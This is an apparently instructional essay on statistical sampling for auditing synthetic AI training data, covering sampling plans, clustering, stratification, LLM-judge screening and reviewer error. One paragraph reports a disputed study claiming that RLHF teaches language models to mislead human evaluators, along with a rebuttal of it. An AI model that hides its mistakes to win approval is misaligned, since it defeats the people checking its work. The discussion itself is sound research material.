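If a developer accepts any corpus with at most two rejections in 60 items, a corpus with a 5% defect rate will pass 42% of the time, so passing does not guarantee that no more than about 3% of the corpus is defective. Refusing a corpus at the first rejection solves that problem, but it also refuses nearly half of all corpora with a 1% defect rate. Reading 200 items can distinguish a 2% defect rate from a 5% one much better than reading 60 can at any tolerance.

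To design a sampling plan, the developer chooses a rejection rate at which a batch should nearly always pass and a higher rate at which it should rarely pass. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary risks are 5% for refusing a batch at the lower rate and 10% for accepting one at the higher rate. Its example uses a batch of 1,000 items and rates of 1% and 5%. Both conditions are met if reviewers read 134 items and accept the batch when they reject no more than three.

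The same chapter gives a double sampling plan with almost the same protection. Reviewers read 88 items, accept the batch if they reject none or one, and refuse it if they reject four or more. If they reject two or three, they read another 88 and accept the batch if they have rejected no more than four in total. The plan can require 176 items, but on average it takes about 106 at a 1% defect rate and 113 at 5%. It saves reading on batches whose quality is clear after the first round. The drawback is mostly practical, because specialists have to be available for a second round that may not be needed.

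Sequential sampling lets an auditor decide after each item whether to accept the corpus, refuse it or keep sampling. In Abraham Wald's version, the auditor tracks how many times more likely the verdicts so far are at a 5% defect rate than at a 1% rate. Each rejected item multiplies this ratio by 5, because a rejection is five times as likely at the higher rate. Each accepted item multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With the customary risks of 5% for wrongly refusing the corpus and 10% for wrongly accepting it, the auditor refuses when the ratio reaches 18 and accepts when it falls to about 0.105.

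The auditor accepts the data after 55 items with no rejections, 95 with one or 135 with two, and refuses it after two rejections in the first 9 items, three in the first 49 or four in the first 90. The audit takes roughly 80 items on average if the true rejection rate is 1%, and roughly 60 if it is 5%. It can run much longer by chance, so the auditor should set a maximum in advance.

The plans in BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assume that defects occur randomly and independently. If one fault in an item makes others likely, the standard advises counting the whole item as either sound or defective, as audits that report the fraction of items rejected already do. The standard allows these plans for a single isolated batch only when the batch is large and the expected defect rate is well below 10%. Many alignment corpora are large enough, but some will have expected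 defect rates that are too high.

### Lot quality assurance sampling

Public health programmes have long made decisions from small samples. In lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS), surveyors visit a small random sample in each district or clinic and classify the place as adequate or inadequate, usually to decide where to send help. *Using LQAS to Monitor and Measure Vaccination Programs* (Valadez, Vollmer and colleagues, 2026) traces four decades of its use, from immunisation to the performance of health workers.

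One standard plan samples 19 children, and an area passes if at least 13 have had the vaccine. This small sample is enough because the plan is only meant to distinguish 80% coverage from 50%. An area with 80% coverage fails about 7% of the time, and one with 50% coverage passes about 8% of the time. The result is much less predictable between those levels. An area with 70% coverage passes about two thirds of the time, and one with 60% about a third. *New tools for evaluating LQAS survey designs* calls the range between 50% and 80% the grey region, where the design places no explicit limit on the risk of misclassification.

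Other surveys have used narrower gaps. *Whom and Where Are We Not Vaccinating?* describes a survey in Niger that checked meningitis vaccination in four groups defined by age and sex. In *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues (2012) compared HIV patients' treatment cards with clinic registers. *Are we doing enough?*, a study of polio campaigns in Pakistan, failed an area if any sampled household had an unvaccinated child. The table restates each plan in terms of failures, to match an audit.

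| Source | Sample | Most failures allowed | Good and bad failure rates | Good place fails | Bad place passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadez and colleagues | 19 | 6 | 20% and 50% | 7% | 8% |
| *Whom and Where Are We Not Vaccinating?* | 30 | 5 | 10% and 30% | 7% | 8% |
| Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues | 76 | 6 | 5% and 15% | 9% | 5% |
| *Are we doing enough?* | 21 | 0 | 1% and 10% | 19% | 11% |

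A narrower gap requires a larger sample. The survey in Pakistan avoided a larger sample only by accepting larger errors. Distinguishing a corpus with 1% defects from one with 5% is harder than any of these tasks, so the success of 19-child surveys doesn't justify a 19-item audit.

The Malawi study is especially useful because supervisors also compared every record at the 19 sites, so the researchers could check whether the samples had classified each site correctly. Sampling correctly classified all 16 sites with at least 95% agreement between cards and register, and the only site below 85%. It classified one of the two sites in between as poor. Using the samples to decide which sites needed a full review would have cut reviewing time from 28.5 hours to about 8. But the study is weak evidence that the method catches bad sites, because it included only one.

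Sampling also did little to clean the data. Without any review, the registers undercounted patients who had dropped out of treatment by 5.6%. With full reviews only at the sites that failed, the undercount was 5.8%, because most of the errors were at sites that passed. A stricter rule, which failed a site at three discrepancies instead of seven, took about 13 hours and reduced the undercount to 2.8%. Similarly, a developer who passes a batch leaves all its unread defects in the training data, and even a few defects per batch can add up across many batches.

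A sampling plan can also require stronger evidence for one verdict than for another. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Assessing Vaccination Coverage Levels Using Clustered Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* (2012) uses samples of 60 children. Up to three unvaccinated children is a pass, four to eight is a warning, and nine or more is a fail. If the children came from a simple random sample, an area with exactly 90% coverage would pass only 14% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that coverage is above 90%. But an area with 95% coverage would not pass about 35% of the time. To save travel, the manual calls for sampling ten children in each of six places, and it warns that errors can reach 20% when coverage varies a lot between those places.

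*Interpreting results of cluster surveys in emergency settings* criticises this kind of asymmetry in a test for acute malnutrition. The test classifies an area as having a rate of at least 10% if surveyors find 14 or more cases among 198 children. When the true rate is 7%, it still classifies the area this way 52% of the time. That might be acceptable if missing a crisis is much worse than sending unnecessary aid. A developer who wants strong evidence of safety may make the same trade-off, but shouldn't treat a failed audit as proof that the corpus exceeds the limit.

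When audits are repeated, pass rates can exaggerate a decline in quality. *Contributing factors to declining vaccination campaign quality and resurgence of polio cases* reports that in one district of Pakistan, 17 of 18 areas passed in 2020 but only 10 of 30 did in 2023. That points to a real decline, but its size is hard to judge from pass rates alone. Under the three-in-60 rule, a drop in coverage from 95% to 90% would cut the pass rate from 65% to 14%. Developers who audit successive batches should therefore record the number of errors found in each sample as well as whether the batch passed.

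### The "8 and 30" rule

NCQA uses a form of double sampling to check whether health plans follow its standards, such as having qualified professionals decide when to deny care. Surveyors start with eight files. If all eight comply, the plan gets the top rating, which is meant for plans with at least 90% compliance. If any file fails, they read 22 more and rate the plan on all 30. The middle rating covers 60% to 89% compliance. The method dates from 1996, and NCQA's *Latest News* page still lists it as a resource.

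The exact 95% interval for eight compliant files out of eight runs from 63% to 100%, which is just enough to rule out the lowest band, below 60%. Valente defends the rule on this basis and acknowledges that a plan in the middle band can get the top rating. By the binomial formula, a plan with 80% compliance passes all of the first eight files 17% of the time. If the top rating otherwise requires at least 27 compliant files out of 30, such a plan gets it 23% of the time overall, compared with 12% if surveyors always read all 30. Under the same rule, a plan with exactly 90% compliance gets the top rating 72% of the time.

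The rule makes sense for finding plans with serious compliance problems without inspecting good plans at length. It would be a poor way to decide whether to accept training data. Eight clean items out of eight are consistent with a corpus in which more than a third of the items are defective, and because reviewers read the other 22 items only after a failure, a bad corpus that passes the first eight by chance gets no further check.

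A small sample can still be enough to show that performance is far below a target. Mpagama, Chamba and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Audit for Integration of Communicable and Non-Communicable Diseases*, examined records at two health centres in Tanzania. Only three of 80 patients with an unexplained productive cough had been evaluated for tuberculosis, against a target of 80%. The Wilson interval runs from 1.3% to 10.5%, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap at those two centres. Similarly, if reviewers reject 40 of the first 50 items in a corpus, the developer can stop reading and fix the pipeline.

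### Comparing two pipelines

A developer who changes a prompt template will want to know whether the new items are better. This takes more reading than estimating one rate, because both rejected fractions are uncertain. For independent samples, Bowyer and colleagues give the standard error of a difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be about 2.80 standard errors. For true defect rates p₁ and p₂, this gives the number of items to read from each pipeline:

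n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 17% to 8% takes about 208 items from each pipeline, or 416 in all. An audit with 100 items from each would miss the improvement about half the time, and one with 50 from each would miss it more than 70% of the time. Finding no significant difference in such a small audit therefore doesn't show that the pipelines are equally good.

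Large differences are much easier to detect. In the audit of reversed preference pairs, 1 of 100 pairs with Gemini prompts failed the strict rule, compared with 33 of 100 with Kimi prompts. The gap is more than six standard errors, so 100 pairs from each were more than enough to detect it. By contrast, detecting that a rare defect has halved from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 items from each pipeline. With 500 from each, the chance of detecting it is only about one in four.

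If both pipelines write items from the same seeds, the auditor can compare the two items from each seed. When difficult seeds tend to produce bad items in both pipelines, this comparison removes some of the variation between seeds, so the audit needs fewer items. It doesn't reduce the number needed when failures are unrelated to the seeds. Suppose again that the defect rates are 17% and 8%, and that 5% of seeds produce a defective item in both pipelines. Then 12% of seeds fail only in the old pipeline and 3% fail only in the new one. Detecting the difference takes about 138 seeds, or 276 items, instead of the 416 items needed without pairing.

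## Drawing the sample across sources, templates and flagged items

A pipeline that turns a few thousand seeds into 300,000 items also repeats its mistakes. If a template requires every dose in milligrams, all its items about insulin may be wrong, because patients measure insulin in units. An outdated guideline can cause errors in every question based on it, and a generator that misreads a rule will probably misread it under many templates.

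The binomial formulas still hold if a computer picks 200 items at random from the full list, because each draw has the same chance of hitting a defect, however the defects cluster. They become unreliable when an auditor picks 12 templates and reads five items from each, or opens a few files and reads what is in them. They are also unreliable when the developer wants to know how the pipeline will do with new templates. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes a similar distinction for texts by the same author, based on whether the texts are everything the researcher wants to describe or a sample of something larger. A thousand items from 12 templates may describe a corpus well, but they provide evidence about only those 12 templates.

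### The design effect

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they sample animals from one farm or patients of one doctor. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* traces the variation in such samples to two sources, the group and the individual. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* considers the extreme case in which all the patients in a practice are identical, so measuring a second one adds no information.

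The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, expresses how alike the members of a group are. For templates, it is 0 when items from one template are no more alike than items from different templates, and 1 when each template produces only sound items or only defective ones. If the auditor reads m items from each template, the design effect is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Dividing the number of items in the sample by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

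If an auditor reads 60 items, five from each of 12 templates, and items from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 60 items then carry as much information as about 27 independent ones. Reading two items from each of 30 templates would raise this effective sample size to 46, and reading 20 from each of three would lower it to 9. An auditor should normally spread the sample over as many templates and seed documents as possible. One exception is data made from long documents, because an expert who has spent an hour on a guideline can check five questions about it almost as quickly as one.

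If reviewers reject three of the 60 items, a Wilson interval that ignores the grouping runs from 1.7% to 13.7%. Anglin instead uses the effective sample size in the Wilson formula, after a second correction for the small number of groups. With 12 templates, the second correction lowers the effective sample size from 27 to about 22, and the interval widens to between 0.9% and 22.6%. In simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, an interval closely related to Wilson's contained the true value 94.7% of the time with both corrections and 93.0% with only the first.

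An auditor can't estimate the correlation ρ from a sample without rejections, because all the verdicts are the same. The auditor has to take a value from an earlier audit or assume a cautious one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the effective sample size as only a rough guide here and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own defect rate. With 12 templates and ρ = 0.3, that model gives an upper limit on the defect rate of about 8% for 60 clean items, compared with 4.9% if the items were independent.

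Clustering in model-written text can be severe. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individuals in their answers, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) corrected standard errors for clustering on three tests of language models. The correction multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test and by 3.05 on another, which corresponds to design effects of 1.2 and 9.3. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. Kaur calculates that a correlation of 0.1 in groups of 25 gives a design effect of 3.4. These figures concern test answers, and the correlation among expert verdicts on training items may be higher or lower.

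Auditors who sample several answers per prompt also have to decide whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur discusses a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. This gives the rate of flagged prompts, but users receive responses, and calculating the rate of harmful responses requires knowing how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

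### What one bad item can reveal

The correlation that shrinks the effective sample also makes each rejection more informative. If 5% of a corpus is defective and ρ is 0.3, an item that shares a template with a known defective item has about a one-in-three chance of being defective (0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95). A rejection is therefore a good reason to read another 20 items from the same template. If most have the same fault, the developer can correct or delete thousands of items that nobody has read, provided the pipeline recorded which template, seed and generator produced each one. The extra 20 shouldn't count towards the rejected fraction, because the auditor chose them for being suspicious.

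The data-labelling company Argilla found a fault of this kind in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of model-graded answers. According to its notes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the team sorted preference pairs by the rating of the preferred response, browsed some of them and noticed a strong mismatch between the overall scores and the answers. Sorting had put examples of the fault near the top of the list.

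### Strata and weights

An auditor who knows where the items came from can divide the corpus into strata and sample each one separately. The obvious strata are generators, sources and topics, because defect rates often vary across them. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) gave four generators the same 150 prompts for synthetic course reviews. Each prompt specified opinions that the review should express, such as a complaint about workload, and an LLM judge checked whether the review expressed them. The reviews expressed the intended sentiment 76% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-5 nano wrote them and 90% of the time when Zhipu's GLM-4.6 did.

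To estimate the rate for the whole corpus, the auditor weights each stratum by its size. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of the corpus and has a rejected fraction f_h, the estimate is the sum of W_h × f_h over all the strata. The weights matter a great deal when the strata differ, as in this invented audit of 300 items:

| Topic | Items in corpus | Share of corpus | Items read | Items rejected | Share × rejected fraction |
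|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 240,000 | 80% | 100 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Law and money | 45,000 | 15% | 100 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Medication | 15,000 | 5% | 100 | 28 | 1.4% |
| Whole corpus | 300,000 | 100% | 300 | 36 | 3.9% |

The reviewers rejected 36 of 300 items, or 12%, but the weighted estimate is 3.9%. The unweighted figure is about three times as high because a third of the sample came from medication, a topic that makes up a twentieth of the corpus. The auditor should also report the rate for each stratum, since readers can't tell from the 3.9% that more than a quarter of the medication items are bad.

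Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the corpus. This would make the weights unnecessary but leave only 15 medication items in the sample. The next table compares three ways of dividing the 300 items, assuming the rejected fractions stay about the same.

| Allocation | Everyday / law and money / medication | Standard error, whole corpus | 95% interval, medication |
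|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 240 / 45 / 15 | 1.07 points | 11–52% |
| Smallest overall error | 198 / 63 / 39 | 0.98 points | 17–44% |
| Equal | 100 / 100 / 100 | 1.20 points | 20–37% |

A simple random sample of 300 would have a standard error of 1.12 points, so equal allocation has a design effect of about 1.15. In return for this small loss of overall precision, the interval on medication is less than half as wide as under proportional allocation. Oversampling a stratum is usually worthwhile when its errors could injure someone. The allocation in the middle row gives the most precise overall estimate by sampling more items from strata that are large or have mixed verdicts, but the auditor needs rough defect rates in advance, perhaps from a pilot.

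A small audit can't support many strata. Four generators, five sources and ten topics make 200 combinations, and 300 items would put one or two in each. A more practical design stratifies on the division likely to matter most and lets random selection spread the sample over the others.

### Letting a model screen everything

An LLM judge can read all 300,000 items, and its flags divide the corpus into two strata. Suppose it flags 15,000 items, or 5%. Experts read a random 150 of the flagged items and reject 90, then read a random 250 of the unflagged items and reject five. The estimated defect rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%, or about 14,700 items. The judge flagged about 9,000 of these and missed about 5,700.

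Experts who read only flagged items would learn that about 60% of the flags are right, but not how many defects the judge missed. They could find the same 60% whether the judge missed nothing or missed 50,000 defects, because every missed defect is among the unflagged items. Reading all 15,000 flagged items wouldn't change that. A sample of unflagged items allows only a loose estimate of the missed defects. The Wilson interval for five rejections in 250 runs from 0.9% to 4.6%, so the judge may have missed anywhere from about 2,400 to 13,100 defects.

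*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used flags from language models to direct human relabelling of two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. The method depends on the models rarely flagging correct translations, and the paper advises checking this on a small calibration set whenever the model or dataset changes. This check helps people avoid wasting time on correct items, but they still have to read unflagged items to find out how many errors the models missed.

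### Sampling the discarded documents

Lawyers check the documents they discard for the same reason. In a large lawsuit, a party may have to hand over every relevant document in a collection too big to read, so lawyers use software to help decide which documents people look at. The standard measure of completeness is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) stresses that recall applies to the entire collection, whatever technology the reviewers used, and that they can estimate it from a random sample.

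Elusion is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that early practitioners estimated it from samples of 2,399 documents, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Under one later rule, reviewers stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* complains that people quote such margins when they only mean a random sample of about 2,400 documents.

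The margin of two points is for a rate near 50%, where it is widest. At an elusion of 1%, the same sample gives a margin of about 0.4 points. But 1% of a million discarded documents is 10,000, and whether missing that many is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the search found. Recall is 90% if it found 90,000 and 50% if it found 10,000. Similarly, in the invented audit, only 2% of the unflagged items were defective, yet the judge missed 39% of all the defects.

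Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, found in a model and two datasets that the documents a search missed were unlikely to contain topics absent from those it found, even at moderate recall. An auditor who only wants to know which kinds of defect occur might therefore do well enough by reading flagged items, unless the judge shares a misconception with the generator.

### Combining machine and expert labels

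Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines machine labels for a whole corpus with expert labels for a random sample. It starts from the machine's defect rate and corrects it by the average difference between the experts and the machine on the items both have judged. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general form. For an audit, it is:

estimate = λ × F + (f − λ × F_s)

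Here F is the fraction the machine flags among the items experts haven't read, F_s is the fraction it flags in the experts' sample, and f is the fraction of that sample the experts reject. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the machine's labels, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. For any λ chosen in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the machine is biased, because the machine's errors affect F and F_s equally on average.

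Suppose the judge flags 5% of the corpus, and experts read 400 random items and reject 24, or 6%. The judge had flagged 26 of the 400, or 6.5%, so flagged items are overrepresented in the sample. With λ = 1, the estimate is 5.0% + 6.0% − 6.5% = 4.5%. With λ = 0.6, it is 3.0% + 6.0% − 3.9% = 5.1%.

The precision depends on how many of the rejected items the judge had flagged. If experts rejected 16 of the 26 flagged items and eight of the 374 unflagged ones, the standard error is 1.19 percentage points for the experts' verdicts alone, 1.06 with λ = 1, and 0.93 with λ = 0.6, which is about the best λ for these data. Experts working without the judge would need to read about 645 items to reach 0.93. When the judge's verdicts are only yes or no, an auditor can get the same 5.1% estimate by treating flagged and unflagged items as strata and weighting them. PPI also works with graded scores.

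A weak judge can make the estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) splits the variance at λ = 1, where the judge's labels get full weight, into two parts. One shrinks with the number of machine labels and is almost zero for a corpus of 300,000. The other shrinks only with the number of expert labels, and its size depends mainly on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If only 5% of items are defective, giving full weight to a judge that agrees with experts on 90% of items produces a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. A well-chosen λ avoids this by giving such a judge little weight.

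*LUCID* (2026) applies the same approach to language model reasoning. A biased predictor rates every step, experts label a sampled subset, and a regression relates the soundness of a step to its other features. An auditor could use a similar regression to test whether long answers or answers on certain topics have more defects. Every version of PPI treats the expert verdicts as the truth, so it can't correct the experts' mistakes.

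### A human check of 300 synthetic reviews

Aperstein and Apartsin tested an automatic score against human readers on a synthetic corpus. GPT-5 nano wrote the 10,000 course reviews, with instructions to express opinions on one to three of 20 aspects of a course, such as workload or exam fairness. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each review by the share of its declared opinions that the text supported.

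The researchers then drew a stratified sample of 300 reviews containing 610 declared aspects, and three annotators labelled it independently. The annotators saw each review and the name of an aspect, but not the sentiment the generator was supposed to express. They marked whether the review expressed the aspect and with what sentiment, and the majority vote set the final label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was 0.70 on whether the aspect was present but only 0.49 on sentiment.

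The majority found the declared aspect in 70% of cases. The share rose with the judge's score:

| Quarter of the sample, by judge's score | Mean score | Declared aspects | Majority found the aspect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.10 | 152 | 54.6% | 46.7–62.3% |
| Second | 0.42 | 152 | 71.1% | 63.4–77.7% |
| Third | 0.73 | 152 | 75.0% | 67.6–81.2% |
| Highest | 1.00 | 154 | 78.6% | 71.4–84.3% |

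Aspects from the same review aren't independent, so the researchers also computed intervals by resampling whole reviews. The highest and lowest quarters differed by 24 percentage points (interval 12 to 36). The interval for the overall 70% was 66% to 74%, barely wider than if all 610 verdicts had been independent, because each review contributed only about two verdicts.

The score is clearly informative, but it would be a poor guide to finding all the defects. Annotators failed to find about 184 declared aspects, and only 69 of those were in the lowest-scoring quarter, so someone who read just that quarter would have missed more than 60% of them. In the highest-scoring quarter, the judge had found every declared opinion supported, yet the annotators couldn't find 21% of the aspects. The lowest quarter's 55% is less surprising, since the judge marks a review down for the wrong sentiment even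 when the aspect is there.

Sentiment was the weaker part of the labels. The annotators' verdict matched the declared sentiment in 38% of cases, close to the 42% that a stricter judge, GPT-5.2, had found in a separate sample of 250 reviews. Both figures cover only the opinions the generator was told to express. A review might also praise the lecturer without a label for it, and annotators who saw only declared aspects could not report that.

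## Errors that reviewers miss

The sampling formulas treat every verdict as correct, but reviewers accept some defective items. Some of the errors they miss are visible in a single item, and slower reading or a different specialist might have caught them. Others show only when someone compares many items, and at least one known effect passes through data in which even a perfect reader would find nothing wrong. All of them lower the rejected fraction, so an auditor can't tell from a low fraction which errors got through.

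### Falsehoods and omissions

A false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. If an answer about vaccine storage is correct except that it gives the maximum temperature as 10°C instead of 8°C, the reviewer will see no reason in the wording to look up that number.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured which errors people catch. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and planted errors in some of the figures. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing slips and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the task's definitions, although those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Each participant saw only ten tables, so one hard table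 could have moved these percentages a lot. Still, a written guide doesn't ensure that reviewers apply it.

Training on human approval may make models better at hiding their mistakes, but one paper's evidence for this has been challenged. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's false positive rate in judging the model's answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but the 24% and 18% figures can't be used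 to estimate how many errors an audit will miss.

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there, as *For the record* observes in a review of AI-written clinical notes. They also seem to be more common. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of 100 AI-written clinical summaries, of which two contained invented facts and 25 left something out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts and reported missing information more often than invented information.

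*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians revised the drafts, and all but the least experienced removed the invention. The researchers then checked the notes the same physicians had written by hand for the six patients whose drafts had omissions. In 21 of these 36 notes, the physician had left out the same thing as the AI. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details weren't critical to safety, and they may be right. But it also limits how much it would help to have reviewers list what a good answer needs before they read the one under review, because their lists may have the same gaps.

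### Long answers and unfamiliar subjects

If one of an answer's 40 factual claims is false and a reviewer has time to look up only ten, chosen at random, the chance of checking the false one is 25%. Experts do better when they recognise an error without looking it up, but they may also stop too soon. Psychologists who study how people search images describe a quitting threshold, the time someone will look before deciding that the target isn't there. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the first two pages of an answer probably skims the third, though the quitting-threshold experiments used images, not long texts.

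In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the participants who took longest caught more errors, but they also marked more correct figures as wrong. An auditor with long answers to check can ask reviewers to record which claims they looked up, so that accepted claims aren't mistaken for verified ones.

Many answers also span more than one specialty. In an invented item, a man with epilepsy has lost his job after a seizure at work and asks whether to change his medication and how long he has to bring a claim. A neurologist can judge the medication advice but may not know the legal deadline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and people defer to it more as it becomes harder to check. If reviewers can only accept or reject an item, many will accept what they can't fault, so they need a way to mark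 part of it as outside their field and pass it to someone else.

### Rare defects

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established it, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

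At those rates, the effect could noticeably distort an audit. A sample of 500 items from a corpus with a 2% defect rate contains about ten defective items. Reviewers who miss 7% of them would reject about nine, while those who miss 30% would reject about seven.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They found a large increase in the evidence people demand before reporting a target, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from everything else.

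A reviewer who requires stronger evidence before rejecting an item will miss more defects but raise fewer false alarms. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 7% of defective items and wrongly rejects 7% of sound ones. Under the standard signal detection model, if the same reviewer became so reluctant to reject items that they accepted 30% of defective ones, they would wrongly reject less than 1% of sound ones.

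The average of 1.8 may be too high. Effects were larger in smaller studies, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues were also able to get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

It is less clear that the effect carries over to reading text, partly because reviewers in an audit seldom learn whether their judgments were right. The shift was larger in experiments where people got this feedback after every image. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without it, the bias can disappear or even reverse. In some classification experiments, people who got no feedback widened a category as its members became rarer, counting borderline cases they would earlier have left out. An expert who has read 150 sound answers might therefore start to reject stilted or slightly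 incomplete ones just to have something to report. The auditor has to measure whether a particular panel drifts towards leniency or strictness.

Some researchers have reduced misses by inserting short runs with many targets and immediate feedback between longer runs without feedback. An auditor could similarly start each session with a batch of known defects, provided the auditor excludes those items from the rejected fraction.

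### Reviewers who trust the AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Reviewers of synthetic data see two such outputs, the text and the label or score an LLM judge has given it.

Recent trials show that bad AI advice can mislead professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that saw the unaltered advice.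 About 70% of the participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier study of 27 radiologists that found much larger effects. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

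Other evidence suggests that experts resist bad advice fairly well when the work is familiar. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 cases, or about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the studies with the clearest automation bias often used online workers who had no knowledge of, or stake in, what they were judging. The bias was much weaker or absent when domain experts did tasks from their own jobs.

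An audit differs from all these studies because an auditor's job is to find fault with what the AI wrote, whereas a physician with a patient wants a diagnosis and treats the AI as help. That should make auditors more sceptical of the text, but it does less to protect them from being swayed by a label showing that an LLM judge preferred the second answer by 31 votes to one. The simplest precaution is to hide labels and scores until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, as the annotators' instructions required in the audit of reversed preference pairs.

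Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, who again saw planted errors in half the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues. But the traffic light is itself AI advice, and a green light on a faulty item could make a reviewer less careful. LLM judges miss errors that specialists find, as happened in the clinician's review of the MeditronFO data.

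The design of the review form also matters. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy didn't suffer. An audit form that requires a paragraph of explanation for each rejection but only a click for each acceptance probably encourages reviewers to accept. Asking for a one-line reason either way would remove this difference in effort. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants had no clear effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more, as sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

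### Patterns across many items

Some faults appear only across many items. Suppose that whenever an employee in a corpus discovers a safety problem, the assistant suggests raising it with a manager. The advice is sensible, so reviewers will accept it every time. A model trained on thousands of such answers may never mention a regulator, even to someone whose manager caused the problem.

A small sample can reveal a common slant if someone counts how often it appears. If the preferred response is longer in 130 of 200 random pairs, the Wilson interval for the whole corpus runs from 58% to 71%, so the labels clearly correlate with length. Reviewers who judge one pair at a time never produce that count. A computer can measure features as simple as length across the entire corpus, so the experts are more useful for suggesting what else to count.

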